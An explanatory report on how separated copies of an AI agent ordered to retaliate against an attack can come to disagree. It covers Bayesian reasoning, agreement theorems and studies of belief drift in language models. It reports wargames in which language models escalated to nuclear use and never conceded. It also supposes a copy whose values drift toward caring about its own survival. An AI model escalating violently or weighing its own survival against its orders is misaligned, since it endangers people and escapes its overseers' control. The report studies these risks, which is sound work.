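# How separated copies of an AI come to disagree about attack, blame and retaliation

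## What are separated AI copies, and why might they be asked to retaliate?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking in information, choosing an action, carrying it out and taking in the result. Because the agent is software, whoever runs it can copy it. The copies start out identical, but if they lose contact, each continues with only the information that reaches it, and in time they may hold different beliefs and act differently on the same order. These differences matter little for most orders, but a copy ordered to punish an attack will either punish someone innocent or leave a real attacker alone if it is wrong about whether the attack happened.

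In this report, a *copy* is a running AI agent that began with the same weights, memory and instructions as others. The *originator* is the person, institution or AI that made the copies and gave them their instructions. The *coordinator* keeps the copies informed and can change their orders; the originator may also be the coordinator. *Separation* is the period in which a copy cannot exchange trusted messages with the coordinator or the other copies. A copy that receives messages but cannot tell whether they are genuine is in much the same position as one that receives nothing. The *standing instruction* is the order the copies receive before separation that sets when and against whom to retaliate.

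### What the copies share, and for how long

Copying an agent means copying its weights, memory, context and instructions. The weights are the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns one piece of text into the next. The memory is the notes and files the agent keeps between sessions. The context is the text the model is currently working on, such as a conversation or a sensor log. The instructions are usually part of the context, but they are listed separately because someone wrote them to govern everything else.

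Ordinary use does not change the weights of today's language models, so copies come to differ mostly through context and memory. When two people open chats with the same model, they briefly have two copies in the sense just given, but the copies differ as soon as each person sends a first message. Sharing weights does not guarantee that copies will behave alike. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, gives the example of weights that produce a polite assistant named Claude but could equally produce a sneaky one named Fraud, depending on the text that sets the scene.

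A language model can produce different outputs from identical text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software normally uses those probabilities to pick one at random. An operator can switch the randomness off, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The AI company Thinking Machines did this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), then asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times in the same words. The runs still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

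The texts differed because computers round the results of long sums, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. When the engineers made the order constant, all thousand texts came out the same, but the server ran more slowly. The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" is trivial, but an agent uses its earlier output as context for its next step, so a small early difference stays in the record and can lead to larger ones. The fix also requires every copy to receive the same input, and separated copies do not.

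### Why anyone would want them

The reason to give such copies an order to retaliate comes from the theory of deterrence, which concerns how threats prevent attacks. A threat to answer an attack deters only if something able to answer survives it. If one blow can destroy the victim's whole arsenal, the threat is empty, however sincerely the victim makes it. Strategists call the ability to hit back after absorbing the first blow a *second strike*. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which draws on older work on nuclear brinkmanship, shows how much depends on survival. Let π be the probability that a first strike wipes out the other side's means of reply, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize V exceeds

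V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker who is 90 percent sure of destroying everything will strike for a prize worth a little over 12. At 50 percent the prize must be worth more than 102, and at 10 percent more than 910. The survivors' reply must also get through any defences. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), each Cold War superpower recognised that missile defences could upset the balance that deterred both from striking first.

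Copies of an AI agent seem well suited to this role. They are cheap to make, they can run on any hardware good enough for them, and losing one destroys no knowledge that the rest lack. If each of ten copies had an independent 20 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survived would be about 89 percent. But their chances may not be independent, because copies with the same weights are likely to share the same flaws, and a hack that works on one may work on all ten. To address this danger, Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, recommends borrowing containment from nuclear command. Containment limits how much of a force any one compromised element can reach and avoids a vulnerability common to the whole force.

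Dispersing copies helps them survive, but it also makes it likely that they will have to decide alone. An attack serious enough to call for retaliation may well destroy the coordinator or the links to it. The Soviet Union prepared for this situation with a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If the system could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official who operated it, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. If AI copies replaced this human official, machines would both weigh the evidence and act on it.

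Some strategists see an advantage in automating retaliation. Once an attack has happened, retaliation brings nobody back and may provoke another attack, so an attacker may gamble that the survivors will decide against it. Automation makes that gamble less attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public, in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Russia is the aggressor in this scenario, and Schwartz and Horowitz present the result as a warning, but it suggests why a state might accept the risks of taking its own people out of the decision.

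### What exists, and what Payne simulated

As far as the public record shows, no AI force of this kind exists, though a secret one would not appear there. AI is, however, moving into neighbouring systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes the integration as under way and the safeguards as missing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early-warning systems that use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and presents AI's role in them as a question that modernisation is making more pressing. Human authority over launch remains the accepted principle, and Kenneth Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), states have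 yet to turn that principle into operational safeguards.

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, has nevertheless tested what language models do when they hold such codes in a game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to the regime's survival. On every turn, each player assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Both players then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as descriptions, without numbers or ranks. The simulation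 occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or unauthorised action, and only that player knew.

The players used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and in 76 percent at least one side threatened a strategic strike. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, once just short of strategic war and once well short of it, and the accident rule raised the action to strategic war. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe. No player ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

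GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game that had a deadline, so the same weights produced a cautious player or a dangerous one depending on circumstances. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Pairing two copies of one model did not reliably keep the peace either. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2, in a different scenario, played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But those copies had opposing roles and briefings from the start, and no player in the tournament had lost touch with its own side, had to work out from fragments whether an attack had happened, or was carrying out the order of someone who might be dead. The results give reason to doubt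 that language models would show restraint by default, but they provide almost no evidence about whether isolated copies would agree with one another.

### Copies A, B and C

In a simple invented case, an originator makes three copies, A, B and C, and sends each to a different place. All three carry the same standing instruction: if an attack has destroyed the coordinator, impose a stated penalty on the attacker. The penalty could be a missile strike or the seizure of funds, and the reasoning is the same as long as it harms the attacker. That condition may not always be met. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a philosophical paper on a hypothetical war between AI systems and people, points out that an AI adversary might have no cities or territory to threaten.

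Each copy starts by assigning a 1 percent probability to such an attack. This is its *prior*, the probability it assigns to a claim before considering new evidence. The probability it assigns afterwards is its *posterior*. The originator has told the copies that retaliating when there was no attack is nine times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. A copy should therefore retaliate only if it thinks the probability of an attack is above 90 percent, which is its *retaliation threshold*. Even a copy that is sure there was an attack still has to decide who carried it out, which is called *attribution*.

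Then the links go down. Some weeks later, A has retaliated and B has not. This could have happened in four different ways.

The simplest reason copies disagree is that they have seen different things. Suppose A's instruments registered an explosion at the coordinator's site, while B noticed only that the messages had stopped, which a cut cable could also explain. A's probability that the coordinator was destroyed rises a lot and B's rises a little, and both have reasoned correctly. If they could share their evidence, they would agree again. They are also still following the same *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every body of evidence a copy might have. Given what each copy knew, the originator's rule required A to act and B to wait.

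*Inference drift* is harder to spot. It is a change in how a copy weighs evidence, rather than in the evidence it has. The weight of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose B and C have the same file, but B treats a week's silence as twice as probable after an attack as without one, and C treats it as fifty times as probable. Their estimates of the chance of an attack will differ widely. Some of that gap may still come from different evidence. If B has spent a year logging dropped connections that proved harmless, its low ratio rests on something it has learned, and C should move toward that ratio after reading the log. Only the gap that remains after C has read it is inference drift.

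Copies can also agree on every fact and still disagree about what they were told to do. Suppose an intruder has wiped the coordinator's systems but left the building and its staff unharmed. A thinks the attack has "destroyed" the coordinator, and C does not. "Attacker" is ambiguous in the same way when one party ordered the strike and another carried it out. More news from the site will not settle either dispute, though evidence of what the originator meant might.

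Lastly, a copy may undergo *value drift*, a change in what it aims at or how it weighs outcomes. B may now rate a mistaken retaliation as thirty times as bad as an unanswered attack, while the originator rated it as nine times as bad. B's threshold for retaliating is then about 97 percent. At a posterior of 95 percent, B holds back and A, which has kept the originator's weighting, retaliates, although they agree about the evidence and the meaning of every word in the order. Alternatively, B may have begun to care about its own survival, which retaliation would put at risk.

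All four look the same from outside, because an observer sees only that one copy has acted and another has not. Copies that behave alike may also have changed, since two changes can cancel each other out. A copy that has become too quick to read silence as an attack, and also more afraid of mistakes, may for a time do just what an unchanged copy would have done. Detecting this requires comparing its reasoning with that of a *reference copy*, a stored, unchanged copy that can be started afresh and consulted, but the reference copy is usually out of reach during separation.

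## How do copies that start out identical come to believe different things?

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence ought to change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75 percent is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

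Suppose two copies know that a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and both start with odds of 1 to 1 that it is weighted. Heads is one and a half times as probable if the coin is weighted (3/4 against 1/2), so each head multiplies the odds by 1.5. Tails is half as probable (1/4 against 1/2), so each tail halves them. The first copy sees four heads in four tosses, and its odds rise to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84 percent that the coin is weighted. The second copy sees two heads and two tails in four other tosses of the same coin, and its probability falls to 36 percent. The copies started with the same prior, interpreted heads and tails in the same way and calculated correctly, but they now disagree about whether the coin is probably weighted.

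If each copy sent the other its list of tosses, both would multiply all eight ratios and arrive at 74 percent. They would have to count a toss only once if both had watched it. The order of the tosses would make no difference, since a product is the same in any order, and the wording of the lists would make no difference as long as the facts were the same. Copies that reasoned by Bayes' rule could therefore disagree only if their evidence differed.

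### Why copies in contact should agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on different information. A fact is *common knowledge* when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge in ordinary conversation by telling each other what they are.

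In the proof, each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups. The person knows which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within a group apart. The smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two people is made up of whole groups from the first person's sorting, and also of whole groups from the second's. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for an event is q₁, that probability must be q₁ in every one of their groups inside the set, so the event's probability across the whole set is also q₁. If it is also common knowledge that the second person's probability is q₂, the same argument shows that the event's probability across the set is q₂, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

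Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally probable states, α, β, γ and δ. The first person can tell only whether the state is in the pair α and β or the pair γ and δ, and the second can tell only whether it is δ. The event is that the state is α or δ, and the true state is α. The first person therefore gives the event a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but neither changes their own. The disagreement can persist because the second person does not know that the first knows the second's probability. The second cannot rule out γ, and in γ the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

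The theorem fits copies better than it fits people. The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions still often disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. A common prior is an idealisation for people, but copies do have one at the moment of copying because they are identical, and each knows that the others have it too.

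Other conditions are less certain to hold. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. One is that the two people have common knowledge of the prior they share, which new copies can easily satisfy. Another is that they have common knowledge that each updates by Bayes' rule. The experiments described below give reason to doubt that language models update this way.

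Aumann also showed how two people might reach agreement. Suppose they consider every possible bias of a coin equally probable, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. Once they announce these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose each makes four tosses without knowing how many the other has made. If one gets three heads and a tail, and the other three tails and a head, their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3. But neither can tell whether the other's figure rests on one toss or several, so each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses. They keep announcing and revising their figures until they match.

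In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people who keep telling each other their updated probabilities for an event must eventually agree, if they have a common prior and each can receive only finitely many different pieces of information. For any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 rounds and agree only in round n.

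The probability they agree on can also be worse than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose two copies each see a different fair coin and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each says 1/2 and learns nothing from hearing the other say the same, so they agree at once, although a single message reading "mine is heads" would have settled the matter. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, and that exchanging probabilities once almost always brings both sides to the probability that pooled evidence would give. This is because an exact probability usually reveals what a copy saw to a listener who knows what it might have seen. A rounded report such as "about 70 percent" reveals much less, so copies that can talk only briefly would do better to send their logs than their conclusions.

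### What an unreliable link takes away

Separation removes these conditions at different speeds. The copies lose common knowledge of each other's posteriors as soon as one receives news that it cannot pass on. Knowledge of what the other copy might be seeing lasts longer. At first each copy knows where the others are and what instruments they have, but after a year it may not know which instruments still work. The copies still started with a common prior, and each can use it to estimate what another would conclude from a given piece of evidence. That estimate is reliable only if the other copy still weighs evidence as it did when they separated.

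An intermittent link would repair much of this damage, but it could not restore common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explain why with an old puzzle about two generals. Their divisions will win if they attack at the same time, but either one will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack unless sure the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives safely. A does not know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

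No number of messages is enough, even if all of them arrive. Suppose some plan works once k + 1 messages have arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Under the plan, neither general ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack whether or not the last message arrived. This means k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, and with no messages the generals have no plan to attack, so the only way to ensure that neither ever attacks alone is for neither ever to attack.

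Halpern and Moses proved more generally that when messages may fail to arrive, or always arrive but with no limit on the delay, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. Even a very small uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. If a message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and nothing in it shows when it was sent, each further level of "I know that you know" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. If the two parties share a clock and the message includes the time it was sent, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge after ε seconds.

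Copies that share a clock can have common knowledge of the time without exchanging messages. They also have common knowledge of the standing instruction, if they received it together, and of whatever else they all learned before they parted. An originator cannot rely on later messages to create common knowledge, but it can write rules tied to dates, such as a rule that every copy should raise its retaliation threshold after a year without contact. Each copy would then know when the others were making the same change, as long as their clocks stayed accurate.

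Copies can still agree. If one complete log gets through in each direction, two copies hold nearly the same evidence and should reach nearly the same posterior, but neither can be certain that the other has received its log. This uncertainty is a serious problem if a penalty works only when several copies act together, and a much smaller one if each copy can act alone. Halpern and Moses also point out that, under suitable assumptions about how often messages get lost, the generals can follow plans that make it highly probable, though not certain, that if one attacks, the other will too.

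### Does time bring them back together?

Some disagreements disappear without any conversation, because enough evidence outweighs the difference in starting point. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the proof, describes two agents who hold different priors about a process and watch the same stream of data indefinitely. If neither agent rules out anything that the other considers possible, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero.

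Two agents' forecasts may never merge if they rule out different possibilities. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the other is certain that the figure is 70 percent, no number of tosses will change either one's mind, and the gap between their forecasts stays at its maximum. Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of about 0.11 and an optimist who gives it about 0.89, both watching a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. The largest gap between their forecasts for any future event starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 tosses. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so getting it down to 0.05 would take nearly 14,000. Strictly speaking, a coin with one fixed bias falls outside the theorem, but a related result guarantees merging here too.

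Blackwell and Dubins assumed different priors and shared data, whereas separated copies have a shared prior and different data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their beliefs will converge. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises a closer match, a 2008 result by Cripps and colleagues. In that model, two agents start with a common prior, and each learns about the same fact from private signals. If there are only finitely many possible signals, and each agent alone would eventually learn the truth, then the truth also becomes approximately common knowledge between them, but this may not happen if there are infinitely many possible signals.

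Copies that never communicate can still come to agree over time, as long as each keeps receiving informative evidence about the same fact and knows what that evidence means. A coin can always be tossed again for more evidence, but an event that happened once leaves a limited number of traces, and a copy may run out of them while it is still unsure.

Two copies can see the same evidence and still disagree if they differ on how far to trust its source. Suppose a sensor shows red on 70 percent of days if a reactor is running and on 30 percent if it is idle, but these figures are reversed if the sensor is wired backwards. Both copies start by giving the reactor an even chance of running. One puts the chance of backward wiring at 1 percent. The other has found miswired instruments elsewhere and puts it at 20 percent. After thousands of days, both are sure that the sensor shows red 70 percent of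 the time, but the first is 99 percent confident that the reactor is running and the second is 80 percent confident. More readings will not narrow the gap, because a running reactor with a sound sensor produces the same pattern of readings as an idle reactor with a miswired one.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that much smaller doubts can have the same effect. They start with any standard model in which two agents know how signals relate to the truth, and therefore learn it and agree. They then add a doubt about how the signals work, and show that even an arbitrarily small doubt can leave the agents with substantially different beliefs in the long run. Each agent can be almost certain that it will learn the truth and that the other will not end up agreeing with it. Such small doubts have this effect when the probability an agent gives to a signal frequency falls slowly as the frequency gets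 further from what it expects, but not when it falls very fast, as in the tails of a normal distribution.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which too much evidence weakens a conclusion. Traces of nuclear material at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. Traces at every site tested would suggest that the detector was faulty or was responding to something else in the ground. Two observers with slightly different ideas about detectors might therefore agree after finding traces at three sites but disagree after finding them at three hundred. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that agents can hold nearly the same beliefs for long periods in the middle of the process before diverging, so a year of agreement doesn't guarantee agreement the next year.

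The proof assumes agents with different priors who see the same public signals. New copies have the same doubts about every instrument, so they would reach identical conclusions from identical data. The result applies to them only after something has given them different ideas about what the signals mean, as when one copy in the sensor example discovered miswired instruments. A long separation provides many opportunities for this to happen.

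### Same model, same facts, different reasoning

These theorems are about ideal reasoners with probabilities, but a language model produces text and may not have anything that behaves like a probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked the model 16 differently framed questions, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. They inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

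For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was framed as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90 percent of what the full set of answers could predict. It is therefore reasonable to say that such a model has beliefs, at least on questions of this kind, and to measure them by asking for a probability.

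Smolin and Wilder then looked at whether a belief belongs to the model or to one running instance of it. They gave 30 cases from each domain to two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and they drew five probability estimates from each piece, making 750 estimates per model and domain. Each model's 25 estimates for a case came from the same weights and the same facts, but they varied. About half of the variance depended on which piece of reasoning the estimate followed, and the other half arose as the model sampled each answer.

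A copy could reduce the later variation by answering the question several times and taking the average, but its earlier reasoning would stay in its context and affect every answer. Two copies that have read the same report and thought about it once may therefore keep disagreeing for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The earlier reasoning accounts for half of the variation, but the total variation may be small. If all 25 estimates for a case fell between 60 and 65 percent, half of that variation would rarely change a decision.

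In a further test, Smolin and Wilder drew 20 pieces of reasoning per case and used the answers from one branch of a model to predict the answers from another. The predictions were usually better than chance, which they take as a sign that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs. Answers from the same branch were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, were included only in the earlier consistency test, so it is unknown whether their branches diverge as much.

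Other repeated-question experiments also find that a model's answers largely agree. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models' answers to the same questions about H5N1 bird flu were very close in meaning, with average scores above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of five styles of step-by-step reasoning. But these scores compare whole texts, so two long answers could differ in one crucial figure and still score highly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured whether answers were right or wrong, which is closer to a decision. Four small open models, including Gemma 3 4B, answered 6,596 versions of 902 school mathematics problems twice, with random sampling switched off. Between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the outcomes changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in roughly equal numbers.

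Two percent is small for a single question, but an agent takes many steps. If each step had an independent 2 percent chance of coming out differently in two copies, they would have about a 13 percent chance of matching on all of 100 steps. Most of the differences might be trivial, like those in the Thinking Machines experiment, unless later steps enlarge them.

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) describes experiments in which a committee of five language-model agents discussed a policy problem for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent argued its case and stated how strongly it favoured each of three options. The researchers first removed every source of randomness, so that exact reruns produced identical records. They then changed only the text describing the problem, giving each scenario 20 versions: the original,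 ten rewordings and nine with different formatting. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same.

The average distance between the committees' preferences still grew over the rounds in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and in many of them the final recommendation changed with the wording. The recommendation was often more stable when the agents gave a single independent judgment without discussion. The wording therefore made some difference from the start, and discussion tended to enlarge it. By Bayes' rule, a rewording that preserves the facts is no evidence about the right policy, so it should not change anyone's view.

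Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through commercial services, with randomness set to its minimum and the prompt unchanged. In one healthcare scenario, the gap between repeated runs grew by about 2 percent a round when all five agents used the same model without special roles, and by nearly 10 percent a round when they used different models. Over the 17 rounds measured, the gap would grow to about 1.5 times its original size at the first rate and 5 times at the second. This result is mildly encouraging for a group of copies, which all use the same model. Shortening the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3 also slowed the growth in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

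Separated copies cannot talk to one another as members of a committee do. But a single isolated copy that keeps rereading its own notes is comparable to a whole committee, because both feed their earlier conclusions back into later ones. If the same mechanism is at work, two copies that receive the same news in different words could reach very different conclusions, and a copy that kept fewer of its old arguments might drift less. This is an inference from the result of Shimao and colleagues, who did not test a single agent over a long period.

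### What a copy's history does to its beliefs

The most obvious difference between separated copies will be what each has been doing. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a model answered the same questions before and after a task. In some trials, the questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and the model either debated them with another company's model or was the target of that model's attempts at persuasion. In the other trials, the model answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, and its task was either to read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures or to research those figures on the web.

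The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of actions that changed after reading. Geng and colleagues measured actions by giving the model a task in which each choice implied a political position.

| Model | Answers, after debate | Answers, after reading | Answers, after web research | Actions, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
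| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 |

The debate figures are high partly because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which models from different companies disagreed, and on which a model might plausibly change its mind. Some of the smaller shifts may be ordinary variation between runs. The reading results are more relevant to separated copies, because nobody was trying to persuade the model, yet its answers still moved towards the politics of what it had read. For conservative texts the shift generally grew with the length of the reading, while for progressive texts it usually appeared early or not at all.

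It is reasonable for a model to change its mind after reading good evidence. To test whether evidence caused the shifts they saw, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and had two models read the rest. If evidence had caused the shifts, removing it should have reduced them. With the conservative texts, 90 percent of Grok 4's answers shifted after it read the full text, and 90 percent still shifted with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. With the progressive texts, 70 percent shifted after the full text, 83 percent with 100 sentences removed, and 53 percent with 200 removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of the text caused most of the shift.

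If so, these models showed inference drift, because their answers changed without new evidence on the question. But the test was small, with six texts and ten questions, and a sentence can be evidence on a question without resembling it. The questions also asked for moral and political opinions, where there may be no fact to be right about. A copy's estimate of whether something happened could be more or less stable than those opinions. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after the models read the texts and do not know how long the shifts last. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

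Copies may not need a long separation for such changes to occur. *AMEL* (2026) tested how a record of earlier verdicts affects a model's next one, using histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgments, nine in ten of which had gone the same way. The effect did not grow with the length of the history. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models on long coding sessions, found that changes in the assistant's usual manner could appear at the earliest point it measured and could persist after a summary replaced the full record. Geng and colleagues found that most of the models' stated opinions changed in the first rounds of a conversation, while their actions changed more slowly and were still changing as the conversations grew longer.

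However, Cochinescu (2026), in *Entropy in Conversational AI*, gave pairs of identical agents different histories and found no measurable separation between them. The agents ran on a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which saw only a short description of its accumulated state and none of the earlier conversation, and the test measured writing style. The result is therefore weak evidence about the beliefs of a capable agent with a full record of its past.

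Two copies can also give the same answer but respond differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) brought models of up to 397 billion parameters to the same belief in different ways, such as showing them a series of outcomes, giving them a summary of the outcomes, or telling them the rate. It then gave every version the same new observations. The belief was easy to change in some cases and very hard in others. After a model had been told a rate, no amount of new evidence changed its answer to one form of the question. With another form that had the same correct Bayesian answer, the model gave the rate as much weight as 54 observations.

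*Same Answer, Different Future* attributes these disagreements to models keeping an answer without the evidence behind it, then deciding again how much weight it deserves each time they reread the text. Aumann's two people with their coin had a similar problem, because a probability of 2/3 looks the same whether it rests on one toss or four. But a person usually remembers roughly how many tosses there were. A copy whose notes contain only the conclusion can't recover that number and has to guess from the wording. Two copies could therefore report the same probability on the day the link came back, receive the same news the next morning, and disagree by the afternoon because they gave their earlier answers different weight.

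Shared weights make copies more likely to agree, but they also make that agreement less informative. If two independent observers each have evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, their combined evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by 16. If two copies have read the same report and both find it convincing, the second copy's opinion adds almost nothing to the first's, because both will share any misreading that comes from the weights. An originator that finds all its copies in agreement still needs to know whether they saw different evidence.

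## How can separated copies disagree about whether an attack happened?

A separated copy will most often notice that no message has come. Silence is evidence of an attack, since a destroyed coordinator sends nothing. But a broken antenna, a failed software update, or a coordinator keeping quiet to avoid detection also produces silence. How far silence should change a copy's mind depends on how often each of these causes would produce it. If the coordinator normally sends a message every hour, a silent week should change the copy's mind a great deal. If it told the copies to expect nothing for a month, a silent week is as probable without an attack as with one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the copy should not change its mind.

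Copies A, B and C each start with a 1 percent probability that an attack has destroyed the coordinator, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose the probability of a week's silence is 5 percent without such an attack and 90 percent after one, rather than 100 percent, because some of the coordinator's transmitters might survive. The likelihood ratio of the silence is then 90 divided by 5, or 18. A notices only the silence.

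B has also lost a second channel, a time signal that the coordinator's staff broadcast from another site. Suppose that signal would stop in 80 percent of attacks and in 2 percent of ordinary weeks, a ratio of 40. C hears the same silence, then receives a short message that all is well, but the message lacks the digital signature that would prove who sent it. Suppose an attacker would forge such a message 10 percent of the time, and a safe coordinator with faulty links would get one out 60 percent of the time, a ratio of 1/6.

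| Copy | Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silence | 18 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| B | Silence, second channel lost | 18 × 40 = 720 | 720 to 99 | 88% |
| C | Silence, unsigned all-clear | 18 × 1/6 = 3 | 3 to 99 | 3% |

All three copies have reasoned correctly, but their conclusions range from near certainty that the coordinator is safe to a strong belief that it is gone. If they pooled their logs and counted the shared silence once, the combined ratio would be 18 × 40 × 1/6 = 120. The odds that the coordinator is gone would then be 120 to 99, a probability of about 55 percent, which differs from the estimate each copy reached alone.

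C's figure depends heavily on what it remembers of the coordinator's habits. If C remembers the coordinator signing everything it sends, an unsigned all-clear is more likely to come from an attacker. Suppose C thinks an attacker would forge one 30 percent of the time and the coordinator would send one only 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and C's probability of an attack rises to 35 percent.

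The figures also change as the silence gets longer. If only one in ten harmless week-long silences lasts a month, a month's silence has a likelihood ratio of 180, and A's probability of an attack reaches 65 percent with no other news. This assumes A's receiver works. A copy with a dead receiver will hear nothing whatever has happened to the coordinator, so it should check whether it can still hear anyone else.

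### When two failures have one cause

Multiplying 18 by 40 is valid only if the two channels fail independently, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. In either case, losing one channel must not make losing the other more likely. A power cut, a solar storm or a fault in B's receiver could stop both channels at once and break this assumption.

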